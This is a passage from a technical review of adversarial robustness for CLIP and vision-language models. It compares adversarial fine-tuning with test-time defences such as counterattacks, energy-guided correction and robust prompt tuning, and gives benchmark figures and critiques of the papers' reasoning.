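| AdvXL-H | ViT-H/14 | the web, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 32.9 | 21.0 |

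At the same size, the web-trained encoder beats FARE in every column, so ΔCLIP's advantage is unlikely to come only from its larger encoder. The amount of training still differs greatly.

The two larger encoders provide better evidence about the effect of narrow data. AdvXL-H had more adversarial training than AdvXLCLIP-H, but the extra training was on ImageNet. It did worse on both clean and attacked images, and its TextVQA score was only half as high. The extra computation can't explain the lower scores, but the ImageNet stage also trained the encoder as a classifier, so part of the damage may come from replacing captions with class labels.

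*Finetune Like You Pretrain* helps to separate images from text. Xing and colleagues trained the same small encoder, ViT-B/32, on about a million images in each case:

| Method | Images | Text | AutoAttack at 1/255, average of 14 datasets (%) | StanfordCars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT | ImageNet | class names | 33.9 | 14.5 |
| AdvFLYP's objective | ImageNet | generated captions | 36.9 | 19.3 |
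| AdvFLYP | the web | web captions | 37.7 | 24.6 |

Nearly four fifths of the average gain came from changing the text and training objective while keeping ImageNet's images. The contrastive loss alone doesn't explain this gain, because it brought no improvement over TeCoA when used with class names. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with detailed captions, and found that describing an object's properties as well as naming it improved zero-shot robustness. So ImageNet's labels seem to be a large part of the problem. Web images helped most on subjects that ImageNet covers thinly, such as car models, and were worse than captioned ImageNet on pets.

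Training on attacked images lowers CLIP's clean accuracy even when the data is varied, at least at this scale. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 unaltered web pairs, average clean accuracy stayed at about 62 per cent. Fine-tuning on the same number of ImageNet images lowered it by 1.6 points. Training on a million attacked web pairs, without added penalties, lowered it by 7.8 points. Most of that loss must come from learning to resist attacks, since unaltered web data didn't lower accuracy.

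More data may reduce this loss of clean accuracy. With 100,000 web pairs, the full version of AdvFLYP reached 53.7 per cent clean accuracy and 31.8 per cent under AutoAttack. With a million, it reached 55.8 and 37.7. If each further tenfold increase added as much clean accuracy, a billion pairs would restore the original model's 62 per cent. That is a long extrapolation from two measurements, and an encoder this small may stop improving much sooner.

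In AdvXL, replacing ImageNet with ImageNet-21K, which has 13 million images in about 19,000 classes, raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.4 points, with encoder size, schedule and number of images processed held constant. The gains are small, but Wang, Li and colleagues measured them on ImageNet itself, where narrow training data should do the least harm. They also found that larger encoders gained more robustness from the larger dataset, so more data and a larger encoder may each help more when combined.

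Model size may matter more than the amount of training data for some kinds of robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models on visible image changes such as geometric masks and artistic styles. The attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Some models trained on carefully selected images were more robust than others trained on far more images. These attacks didn't use gradients, and most of the models had no adversarial training, so the figures are weak evidence about ΔCLIP.

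The comparisons support a narrower claim than *Double Visual Defense* makes. Training on a narrow range of images or on sparse labels reduces generality, and further training on ImageNet can damage even a web-trained encoder. But nobody has trained two encoders of ΔCLIP's size for the same length of time, one on a narrow range of data and the other on varied data, so we don't know how much of ΔCLIP's advantage comes from variety.

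### Cost, access and compatibility

The obvious objection is the amount of compute required. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a ten-step attack makes each training step use nine times as much compute. More efficient schedules reduce this, but few academic groups can get a week on a cluster like the one that trained ΔCLIP.

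One reply is that somebody only has to do the training once. Wang, Li and colleagues have released AdvXL's weights, and Malik, Naseer and Khan built the models in *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) from large robust encoders that others had trained. Reuse doesn't help someone who needs to protect a different model, such as SigLIP 2, because that would require another long training run.

Access to data is less of an obstacle, because ΔCLIP shows that training on a public collection can give about the same average accuracy as training on OpenAI's private one. The results on cars and ImageNet-A suggest that the two collections have different strengths, so users of the public one may lose accuracy on a category that OpenAI's data covered well. Exact replication is also difficult when a collection consists of web links, because links stop working. Xing and colleagues could sample only the LAION entries whose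 links still worked.

Compatibility is a more serious problem for people who already use CLIP. FARE reproduces the original embeddings, so it can replace the encoder in an existing LLaVA model. ΔCLIP learns new embeddings, so its developers had to retrain LLaVA to use it. Malik, Naseer and Khan see learning new embeddings as an advantage, because they think staying close to CLIP's embeddings limits how robust an encoder can become. Their comparison with FARE doesn't establish this, since the web-trained encoders also had far more data and training.

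Retraining LLaVA on attacked images can't replace a robust encoder. When Malik, Naseer and Khan tried it with the original CLIP encoder, the average captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under attack fell to zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues also report that this combination failed completely.

### Attacks beyond the training budget

Adversarial training teaches an encoder to resist particular kinds and sizes of perturbation, but an attacker may use others. AdvXL's results on other kinds are encouraging. Wang, Li and colleagues trained it only on attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value (ℓ∞), then also tested its largest model on ImageNet against attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change (ℓ2) or the sum of absolute changes (ℓ1). The model classified 70.4 per cent of images correctly under the ℓ2 attacks and 46.7 per cent under the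 ℓ1 attacks, compared with 56.2 and 33.8 per cent for the best earlier model.

Larger perturbations are harder to resist. With ΔCLIP as its encoder, LLaVA's captioning score on the COCO dataset was 120.1 on clean images, 100.1 under attack at 4/255 and 76.4 at 8/255, the largest budget used in training. Wang, Xie and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen texts, using ten images for each. The attack succeeded in 1.7 per cent of cases at 8/255. At 16/255, where the changes are easier to see, it succeeded in 55 per cent, compared with 65 for FARE and 27 for TeCoA. Training LLaVA itself on attacks at 8/255 reduced the rate from 55 to 3.3 per cent, but lowered its captioning score on clean COCO images to 108.6.

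## The case for freezing the weights and correcting the image

Adversarial training builds the defence into an encoder's weights. The alternative is to keep the weights that OpenAI released and repair each image before CLIP classifies it. Because its weights don't change, CLIP keeps everything it learned from its 400 million captioned images, and its image embeddings stay aligned with its text embeddings. A user can add such a test-time defence to a running system, or remove it, without training anything.

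The defender doesn't know the image's correct class or whether anyone has attacked it. A change that repairs an attacked image can also spoil a clean one. Freezing the weights protects what CLIP has learned, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy on clean images.

In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing and colleagues proposed the first test-time defence designed for CLIP. Their method, test-time counterattack (TTC), uses CLIP's own image encoder to compute a counterattack, a second perturbation that is added to the incoming image.

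### How TTC works

TTC relies on a property of attacked images that Xing and colleagues call false stability. They added random noise to clean and attacked images and measured the drift ratio $\tau$, which is how far the embedding moves relative to its length. (They also applied this measure to fine-tuned encoders.) With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255, attacked images moved less than clean ones, which is surprising because an attack depends on a precise pattern of tiny changes that noise might be expected to disrupt. Only stronger noise moved attacked images disproportionately far, while the drift of clean images rose steadily with the noise. The team found this pattern in samples of 100 images from each of the usual 16 datasets.

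TTC uses the drift ratio as a gate, a test that decides for each image whether the defence should intervene:

1. Draw random noise of up to 4/255 and add it to the image.
2. Compute the drift ratio. If it is 0.2 or more, treat the image as clean, classify the noisy version and stop.
3. Otherwise, start from that noise and use PGD to find the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest from where it was when the image arrived.
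4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones more weight, and classify the image with this average added.

With $\phi(x)$ for CLIP's embedding of image $x$, the third step looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255.$$

Schlarmann and colleagues devised this attack, and FARE trains encoders to resist a version of it. The attack needs no label, so a defender can run it too. TTC applies it to an embedding that is probably already wrong, whereas an attacker uses it to ruin a good one.

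If $\delta_j$ is the perturbation after $j$ of $N$ steps, the final counterattack is

$$\delta_{\text{TTC}}=\sum_{j=0}^{N}w_j\,\delta_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{\beta j}}{\sum_{i=0}^{N}e^{\beta i}}.$$

With the default settings, $N=2$ and $\beta=2$, the weights are about 0.016 for the initial noise, 0.117 for the first step and 0.867 for the second, so the last step dominates. Because the weights sum to 1 and every $\delta_j$ is within the budget, the weighted average also stays within the budget.

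On the 16 datasets, TTC raised CLIP's average accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255 from 2.70 to 39.17 per cent. Average clean accuracy fell from 61.51 to 59.75 per cent, though it fell much further on a few datasets. Xing and colleagues also adapted two older test-time defences to CLIP. Anti-adversary, which strengthens the model's current prediction, reached 12.01 per cent robust accuracy. Hedge Defense, which raises the loss for all classes, reached 13.81 per cent.

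TTC also scored higher than the encoders that the team fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, the most robust of which reached 28.76 per cent. That comparison is biased towards TTC, because the attacks on the fine-tuned encoders targeted the whole defence, while the attacks on TTC did not account for the counterattack. PCAM, where random guessing would score about 50 per cent, accounts for 3.3 points of TTC's average gain.

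With a larger attack budget of 4/255, the team used five counterattack steps. Robust accuracy rose from 0.09 to 20.63 per cent, and clean accuracy fell to 55.99 per cent.

TTC was less effective on fine-tuned encoders than on the original. It raised FARE's robust accuracy from 20.00 to 33.85 per cent, but TeCoA's by only 2.5 points and PMG-AFT's by only 2.1. TTC's counterattack needs an encoder that responds strongly to small changes in the image, and adversarial fine-tuning reduces that response.

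### Testing the explanation of false stability

Xing and colleagues explain false stability with a first-order approximation. For small noise $n$,

$$\phi(x+n)\approx\phi(x)+J(x)\,n,$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the table of rates at which each entry of the embedding changes with each pixel value. PGD follows a path along which the Jacobian has a strong effect. Random noise spreads over all directions and has only a tiny component along that path. The team concludes that noise moves an attacked image less than a clean one.

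The conclusion doesn't follow from this argument, because random noise also has only a tiny component along the steepest direction at a clean image. If the noise values are independent and uniform between $-\eta$ and $\eta$, the expected squared movement is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J(x)\,n\|_2^2=\frac{\eta^2}{3}\,\|J(x)\|_F^2,$$

where $\|J(x)\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries in the Jacobian. To first order, then, attacked images can move less only if their Jacobian is smaller overall. Knowing which path PGD took doesn't establish that.

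The approximation may also fail at the noise level TTC uses. Noise of up to 4/255 has a Euclidean norm about 2.3 times that of an attack that changes every pixel value by 1/255. If that attack can change CLIP's answer completely, the embedding is unlikely to be close to linear over more than twice that distance.

A more plausible explanation is that PGD stops making progress where the embedding flattens out, leaving the image on a plateau. Weak noise would then have little effect, while stronger noise could push the image off. This conjecture fits both halves of the observation, and comparing the Jacobian at clean and attacked images would test it.

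False stability also depends on the type of disturbance. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* measured drift under slight rotations, shifts, blurring and colour changes instead of noise alone. The embeddings of attacked images moved more than those of clean images, and the movement grew with the attack budget. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* filtered the fine detail out of 1,000 ImageNet images. The embeddings of clean images hardly changed at first, while those of attacked images changed sharply, even for attacks at 1/255. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, found that various transformations shift attacked images in roughly the same direction but clean images in scattered directions.

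These results are compatible with TTC's. Weak random noise leaves most of the attack's pattern in place, but blurring removes much of it, and shifting the image misaligns the pattern with the patches that CLIP's encoder processes.

### Why moving away can lead back

TTC's objective rewards only distance from the current embedding and doesn't use the correct class. In a 512-dimensional space, the embedding can move away in many directions. Any change of answer corrects an error when there are only two classes, but with ImageNet's 1,000, a random change would almost always produce another error. Yet TTC classified 38.41 per cent of attacked ImageNet images correctly, so it must usually move the embedding in a useful direction.

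One possible reason is that the search partly undoes the attack. The attacker has already found a direction in which the embedding changes quickly, and TTC searches for the same kind of direction with four times the budget. Under a linear approximation, however, $\delta$ and $-\delta$ move the embedding equally far, so the search would not favour reversing the attack over extending it. It would favour reversal only if the embedding changed more slowly further along the attack direction.

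Suppose an attack moved an image's embedding by 0.9 units, and another step in the same direction would add only 0.1. Starting from the attacked image, a search for the largest change in the embedding would reverse the attack, because reversing it moves the embedding further than continuing would. Comparing the counterattack with the original perturbation, pixel by pixel, would show how often this happens.

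TTC still leaves a large gap between clean and robust accuracy. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways it fails. The repaired embedding can drift towards unrelated texts or end up close to the strongest wrong class. Flipping the image or adding a little noise can also change the result, which suggests that a single counterattack is unreliable.

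The SCC method uses TTC only as a warm-up. It makes several versions of the partly repaired image, averages CLIP's predictions for them, and uses the average to blend the class texts into a single target. A new counterattack then moves the image's embedding towards that target and away from the strongest rival class. On the same 16 datasets, robust accuracy at 1/255 rose to 51.68 per cent, compared with TTC's 39.17, and clean accuracy was slightly higher at 60.21. Because the target depends on CLIP's predictions, a confident error after the warm-up can pull the image towards the wrong class.

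### Searching in more directions

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, keep TTC's objective and change the search. They argue that following the gradient of distance confines the counterattack to a narrow region, because the attacker was maximising something else, the classification loss. Their method is directional orthogonal counterattack, or DOC. At each step it computes the gradient $g$, scaled to length 1, and draws a random vector $r$. It removes the part of $r$ that points along $g$, scales the rest to length 1, and adds it to the gradient:

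$$r^{\perp}=\frac{r-(r\cdot g)\,g}{\|r-(r\cdot g)\,g\|_2},\qquad d=g+\lambda\,r^{\perp}.$$

DOC then averages $d$ with the directions from earlier steps, a technique called momentum, and moves each pixel value up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of the result. The random part often determines this sign where the gradient is weak but rarely where it is strong, so DOC mostly adds variety in the pixels that affect the distance least.

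DOC also changes the gate. It averages the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and those of several noisy copies, so changes in the embedding's length have no effect. It then uses a weight between 0 and 1 to blend the counterattack with plain noise, instead of switching the counterattack on or off. The paper's text describes the embeddings of attacked images as moving more under noise, the reverse of what Xing and colleagues found. But its formula, like TTC, gives the strongest counterattack to images whose embeddings move least.

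Under PGD-10 at 4/255, DOC averaged 31.02 per cent on the 16 datasets and TTC 21.22. Clean accuracy was 58.26 per cent for DOC and 55.63 for TTC. Jiang and colleagues also tested the two changes separately, averaging over five random seeds:

| Method | Clean (%) | PGD-10 at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 55.66 | 21.43 |
| With DOC's gate | 58.23 | 23.37 |
| With DOC's search | 55.38 | 31.83 |
| With both | 58.27 | 31.04 |

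The gain in robustness comes from the search, and the gain in clean accuracy comes from the gate. The random directions and the momentum were switched on together, so either could account for most of the improvement. Neither uses information about the correct class, which suggests that TTC often fails because its search stops too soon or at a poor point.

### Working from several views

Multi-view guided adaptive counterattack (MAC), the method in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, runs the counterattack on more than one version of the image. By default, it uses the original and one altered copy. It rotates and shifts the copy slightly, and may also blur it, recolour it or add noise. It then averages CLIP's similarity scores for the two repaired versions.

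MAC's counterattack maximises the combined distance that the views' embeddings move. Each view has its own perturbation, so this amounts to maximising each distance separately. The views influence one another only when MAC averages the scores, although the paper describes the counterattack as guided by all the views together.

MAC decides how strongly to counterattack each view by altering it once more and measuring how far its embedding moves. If $d_i$ is that movement relative to the embedding's length, the view receives the fraction

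$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_i-0.7)/0.01}}$$

of its counterattack. TTC intervenes when an image moves little under noise, but MAC intervenes when it moves a lot under these broader changes. The weights are soft in principle, though in practice they work almost like a switch. A movement of 0.68 gives a weight of about 0.12, and a movement of 0.72 gives 0.88.

On ten datasets under 100-step PGD at 4/255, MAC averaged 45.2 per cent accuracy and TTC 6.8. Clean accuracy was 58.7 per cent with MAC, 56.6 with TTC and 58.9 with undefended CLIP. Part of MAC's lead probably comes from its settings, since its counterattack can change pixel values by up to 8/255, twice TTC's limit, and takes four steps. On five other datasets under the weaker PGD-10 attack at the same budget, the gap was smaller, with 36.83 per cent for MAC and 23.93 for TTC.

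The ablations suggest that the gate matters more than the views. Going from one view to several added nearly five points, and averaging the views without a counterattack helped little. MAC's robustness was very low when it used TTC's gate, even with soft weights. This is probably because false stability is a poor sign of attack when the attack is this strong, so the gate leaves many attacked images uncorrected.

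### Using a smoothed copy as a guide

Contrastive Spectral Rectification (CSR) estimates where the embedding should go, which TTC does not do. It bases this estimate on a low-frequency copy of the image, which keeps the broad shapes and smooths away fine detail.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* gives a reason to expect the smoothed copy to help. CLIP's loss is sensitive to medium and high frequencies, so an attacker with a small perturbation budget does the most damage by changing those frequencies. Attacks confined to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much harm as high-frequency attacks at 2/255. Smoothing should therefore remove more of the attack than of the image's content.

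CSR first compares the embeddings of the image and its smoothed copy $x_{\text{low}}$. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, it leaves the image entirely unchanged, whereas TTC adds random noise even to images that pass its gate. Otherwise it takes three PGD steps within a budget of 4/255 to maximise

$$\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\phi(x_{\text{low}})\big)-\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\phi(x)\big),$$

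and keeps the step with the highest value. The first term attracts the embedding towards the smoothed copy, and the second repels it from where it arrived.

Using the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP and PGD-10 at 1/255, the team tested each term alone. The figures below average the paper's results over the 16 datasets:

| Method | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the smoothed image | 56.7 | 34.5 |
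| Repulsion only | 62.6 | 35.5 |
| Attraction only | 63.5 | 36.2 |
| Both | 62.9 | 58.1 |

This is the most direct evidence that repulsion alone is not enough. It recovers many images, but adding a guide raises robust accuracy by more than 22 points. Attraction to the guide is also not enough by itself, because it can at best reproduce the smoothed copy's embedding, and its accuracy is close to that of classifying the copy.

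The combination works differently because it can move the embedding past the guide. If $a$, $b$ and $u$ are the embeddings of the smoothed, incoming and repaired images, all scaled to length 1, the objective equals $u\cdot(a-b)$, which favours moving $u$ further in the direction in which smoothing moved the embedding. If $a$ and $b$ were 60 degrees apart, the objective would be highest with $u$ at 120 degrees from $b$, well beyond $a$. The pixel budget and the small number of steps normally stop the embedding from going that far.

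Going past the guide may also explain why CSR sometimes classifies attacked images better than clean ones. Its accuracy rose from 22.7 per cent on clean images to 31.2 per cent on attacked ones when classifying aircraft models, and from 16.6 to 22.9 per cent when classifying photographs by country. Similarly, SCC's accuracy on PCAM rose from 54.41 to 69.99 per cent. The attacker used the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. Reversing it moves the embedding towards the correct text, even for images that CLIP would have misclassified without an attack. Some of the measured robustness therefore comes from the attacker's access to the correct label.

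CSR's advantage also varies with the encoder. On ViT-B/16, TTC scored 24.5 per cent in the CSR team's rerun, 34 points below CSR. On ViT-B/32, the version that Xing and colleagues used for TTC, averaging the paper's results gives 31.0 per cent for TTC and 40.6 for CSR. That puts CSR only 1.4 points above the 39.17 per cent that Xing and colleagues reported for TTC. On the larger ViT-L/14, CSR reached 64.7 per cent and TTC 28.8.

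The paper's comparison with adversarial fine-tuning is less informative. On ViT-B/16, FARE's accuracy fell only from 50.1 per cent on clean images to 48.9 per cent under attack, far less than in other tests of FARE. The team probably computed the attacks on the original CLIP and reused them on FARE, which would make FARE look more robust than it is.

### Lowering an energy

ET3 (energy-guided test-time transformation) needs neither a smoothed copy nor a wrong embedding to move away from. Mirza, D'Orazio and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense*, define an energy from the scores that CLIP gives to a list of classes. If $z_k(x)$ is the score for class $k$ before the softmax, then

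$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k(x)}.$$

The energy is low when at least one class fits the image well. Energy-based models use such a function to separate typical from unusual data, and attacked images tend to be unusual. ET3 takes one or two gradient steps that lower the energy, and limits the Euclidean length of the total change to the image.

It isn't obvious why this should correct an error. The downhill direction is

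$$-\nabla E(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x)\,\nabla z_k(x),$$

so each class's gradient counts in proportion to its current probability, and on an attacked image the wrong class has the highest probability. ET3 can help only if the correct class's score responds much more strongly to changes in the pixels.

With two classes, this condition is easy to work out. Let $g_c$ and $g_w$ be the gradients of the correct and wrong classes' scores, and suppose they are at right angles. A step of size $\alpha$ then changes the correct class's lead by

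$$\alpha\left(p_c\|g_c\|_2^2-p_w\|g_w\|_2^2\right).$$

If the wrong class has a probability of 73 per cent and the correct class 27 per cent, the step helps only if the correct class's gradient is more than 1.65 times as long as the wrong class's. There is some reason to expect this after an attack, because the attacker looked for directions in which the correct class's score falls steeply, and moving the image the opposite way raises the score again.

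Mirza and colleagues prove that one step makes the classification correct under certain conditions. The classifier must have two classes, and its scores must be linear throughout the region that ET3 can reach. The budget must be large enough to close the gap between the correct class's score and the wrong one's, and $p_c\|g_c\|_2$ must exceed $p_w\|g_w\|_2$ by a factor that depends on that gap. The proof covers both clean and attacked images, with milder conditions for images that the model already classifies correctly.

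For a misclassified image, the last condition is demanding. If the correct class trails by $m$ before the softmax, the theorem's inequalities imply

$$\frac{\|g_c\|_2}{\|g_w\|_2}>e^{2m}.$$

With CLIP's usual scale factor of 100, a similarity gap of 0.01 gives $m=1$, so the correct class's gradient must be more than 7.4 times as long. A gap of 0.03 raises the requirement to about 400 times. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so ET3 can still work when they fail. But the proof guarantees success only when the similarity gap is small or the gradients differ extremely in length, and it doesn't show that CLIP satisfies the conditions.

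The team checked the gradient condition on 1,000 ImageNet images with one adversarially trained classifier. Most images with a longer weighted gradient for the correct class were classified correctly, and the correct class tended to finish further ahead when the ratio between the gradients was larger. Earlier work had found that adversarially trained networks are roughly linear over small regions, so this classifier is a favourable test case, whereas the original CLIP had no such training.

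Most of ET3's classification results also come from adversarially fine-tuned encoders. For ViT-L/14, averaged over 14 datasets including ImageNet, with two attacks from AutoAttack at 4/255, they were:

| Encoder | Clean (%) | Clean with ET3 (%) | Attacked (%) | Attacked with ET3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.42 | 61.25 | 27.66 | 38.64 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.57 | 67.42 | 20.39 | 31.75 |
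| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.69 | 56.09 | 32.85 | 40.93 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.85 | 62.24 | 32.77 | 40.60 |

ET3 adds between 8 and 11 points of robust accuracy and hardly changes clean accuracy. The encoders had already lost clean accuracy during fine-tuning, so these results support correcting the image but not freezing CLIP's original weights. In a separate test on eight datasets with a smaller TeCoA encoder, ET3 raised robust accuracy from 12.26 to 16.51 per cent, while TTC raised it to 13.90.

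The team did use the original encoder in LLaVA. Under attack at 4/255, ET3 raised LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering datasets from 1.0 to 38.8, but it lowered the score on clean images from 76.2 to 73.9. Most of the benefit disappears when the attacker accounts for ET3.

ET3 also depends on its list of classes. LLaVA's task has no fixed categories, so the team computed the energy from the roughly 21,000 labels in ImageNet-21K. When Mirza and colleagues used the same list for classification, the clean accuracy of FARE trained at 4/255 fell from 61.85 to 58.59 per cent. They found that the encoder often matched pictures of cats and dogs to labels such as "pet food". Lowering the energy then strengthened the features that fit the wrong label.

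## The case for correcting views, prompts or embeddings instead of pixels

A counterattack repairs an image by searching for another change to its pixels. A defender can instead keep CLIP's weights frozen and classify several altered copies of the image (views), adjust the prompts, or move the image's embedding after the encoder has computed it. The attacker fits a perturbation to the exact pixels of one image, one set of prompts and one pass through the encoder, so the perturbation may stop working if any of these is different. In most of the experiments below, the attacker targets CLIP alone and doesn't know about the defence.

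### Averaging over altered copies

The simplest of these methods is test-time transformation ensembling (TTE), which flips and crops the image, classifies each copy and averages the predictions. Flipping a picture of a cat leaves the cat recognisable, but it also mirrors the attack's pattern of tiny changes, so the pattern no longer affects the encoder in the same way. TTE assumes that flips and crops damage the attack more than the content. This assumption fails when a crop leaves out the object, or when the attack is strong enough to survive in most of the copies.

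In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) tested TTE with nine copies on 13 of the usual 16 datasets, using ViT-B/32 and PGD-10 at 4/255. Clean accuracy rose from 62.6 to 63.0 per cent, but robust accuracy was only 8.6 per cent. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang and colleagues measured TTE's robust accuracy at 23.7 per cent against a weaker attack at 1/255, using ViT-B/16 on all 16 datasets.

TTE's robust accuracy also changes from run to run. Over three runs by Su and Balogh, its average had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 0.05 for the counterattack method TTC. On STL10 the standard deviation was 11.8 points. If each image received its own random crops, this variation would almost disappear over thousands of test images, so something shared across a whole run, such as one set of crop positions for every image, probably caused it. Averaging may also leave the correct and wrong classes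 nearly tied on many attacked images, so a small change in the crops changes the prediction. On clean images the standard deviation was only 0.13 points.

Using more views of an image helps against attacks but can lower clean accuracy. *T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a plain average over 64 views on eight datasets, seven of them from the usual suite. With ViT-B/16, robust accuracy was 31.8 per cent under 100-step PGD at 4/255, and clean accuracy fell from 61.4 to 58.4 per cent.

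### Prompts learned in advance

Like CoOp, adversarial prompt tuning (APT) learns prompts made of numbers instead of words. It trains them on attacked images, with much the same objective as TeCoA, but leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. Some versions learn only text prompts, while others add learned inputs to the image encoder. Both adjust far fewer numbers than fine-tuning does.

The prompts can still overfit to the dataset used to learn them. *TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tuned three versions of APT on 16 ImageNet images per class and tested them on ImageNet and ten other datasets. With ViT-B/16 and AutoAttack at 1/255, their average robust accuracy was between 15.6 and 17.2 per cent. The version with separate text and image prompts scored only 1.5 per cent on aircraft. Its clean accuracy on EuroSAT was 17.2 per cent, whereas undefended CLIP usually scores about 42.

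Tuning on the target dataset avoids this mismatch, but it needs labels, so the result is no longer zero-shot. Liu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, list results for APT tuned on 16 labelled images per class from each of ten datasets. Robust accuracy averaged 22.0 per cent for ViT-B/32 under 100-step PGD at 4/255, while clean accuracy fell from 63.7 to 56.1. Clean accuracy rose from 67.0 to 84.4 per cent on flowers but fell from 78.7 to 33.3 on dishes. (A loss that large suggests that the encoder had also been through adversarial fine-tuning, which APT's users sometimes add.)

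### Prompts adjusted for each image

A defender can instead tune the prompt on the incoming image, without labels or a training set. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), a method for handling unusual but unattacked images, makes many views of the image and adjusts the text prompt until CLIP's average prediction over them is more confident. It does almost nothing against attacks. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, adapted it as follows:

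1. Make 63 randomly altered copies of the image, giving 64 views with the original.
2. Classify every view and keep the most confident ones, which have the lowest entropy.
3. Change the text prompt in one gradient step so that each of these views becomes more confident.
4. Give every view a reliability score, which is its average similarity to its nearest neighbours among the views.
5. Classify all 64 views with the new prompt and average the predictions, giving more weight to reliable views.

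Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction $p$ is. It is $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. TPT minimises the entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$. For $B$ selected views, Sheng and colleagues split this quantity into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big[H(p^{b})+\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{b}\,\|\,\bar p\big)\Big].$$

The KL term rewards agreement between each view's prediction and the average. This is harmful on an attacked image, because CLIP's prediction for the attacked image itself is often very confident and wrong. Suppose CLIP gives 99 per cent to "dog" for that image, but 70 per cent to "cat" and 30 per cent to "dog" for an altered copy. The average is 64.5 per cent "dog", so TPT pushes the predictions for both views towards "dog".

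R-TPT drops the KL term and lowers the entropy of each view separately. The prediction for the altered copy then shifts further towards "cat". The altered copy also influences the prompt more than the original does, because its entropy changes about four times as fast for a given change in the gap between the two classes' scores. The prediction for the original is already almost certain.

Prompt tuning contributes less to the defence than the averaging does. With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder and PGD at 1/255, the paper gives these averages over ImageNet and four shifted versions of it:

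| Method | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 44.2 | 0.3 |
| Prompt tuning alone | 47.2 | 0.7 |
| Plain average of views | 42.7 | 29.5 |
| Reliability-weighted average | 44.8 | 33.4 |
| Prompt tuning and plain average | 46.7 | 34.2 |
| Full R-TPT | 47.1 | 35.4 |

Averaging provides nearly all the robustness, and prompt tuning mainly restores the clean accuracy that averaging loses. The figures for prompt tuning alone are the same as the paper's results for the older TPT, so the ablation doesn't show how much dropping the KL part helps.

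In another experiment, Sheng and colleagues computed attacks on DTD's textures with six prompt templates, including "a toy" and "art of the". CLIP remained vulnerable to all of them, which suggests that an attack doesn't depend on one prompt. Changing the prompt without also changing the image is therefore a weak defence.

Sheng and colleagues report an average robust accuracy of 41.2 per cent for R-TPT on the eight datasets, with ViT-B/16 and PGD at 4/255. But their column for attacked aircraft images repeats the clean accuracies, so even undefended CLIP appears to score 23.9 per cent. Substituting the 13.2 per cent that Jang and colleagues report for R-TPT on aircraft lowers its average to 39.9. Average clean accuracy was 61.1 per cent, close to the original 61.4.

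R-TPT also did well in an independent test by Wang and colleagues. With ViT-B/16 on the usual 16 datasets, it reached 51.2 per cent robust accuracy at 1/255 and 63.3 per cent clean accuracy, close to undefended CLIP's 63.6. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, R-TPT averaged 42.8 per cent on pets, flowers, dishes and cars, where TTC scored zero.

R-TPT assumes that the attacked original stands apart from its altered copies and that copies that agree with each other are likely to be classified correctly. Su and Balogh object that wrongly classified copies can also form tight clusters. Reliability weighting would then strengthen the error.

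Two later methods judge the views differently. *SS-TPT* (2026) scores each view's quality and uses the scores to tune the prompt and make the final prediction, which helps when there are few views. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) uses the model's attention to find parts of the image that still identify the object. With ViT-B/32, its robust accuracy was 5.0 points higher than R-TPT's, and clean accuracy rose from 57.4 to 58.6 per cent.

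### Starting from robust prompts

TAPT (test-time adversarial prompt tuning) tunes prompts both in advance and for each test image. It starts from prompts that APT learned on ImageNet, so it needs labelled data for the advance tuning but none from the target task. It then makes 64 views of each image, keeps the tenth with the most confident predictions, and adjusts both text and image prompts in a single step. Unlike R-TPT, it can change the image embedding, because its image prompts pass through the image encoder.

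TAPT minimises the entropy of the average prediction, including the KL part that R-TPT removes. It also compares the mean and variance of the views' features, at every layer of the encoder, with values computed from ImageNet. One set of target values comes from prompts trained on clean images and the other from prompts trained on attacked ones. The full loss is

$$L_{\text{entropy}}+\alpha L_{\text{adv}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{clean}},$$

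with $\alpha=0.5$ by default. The two alignment terms measure the distance from the robust and clean ImageNet values.

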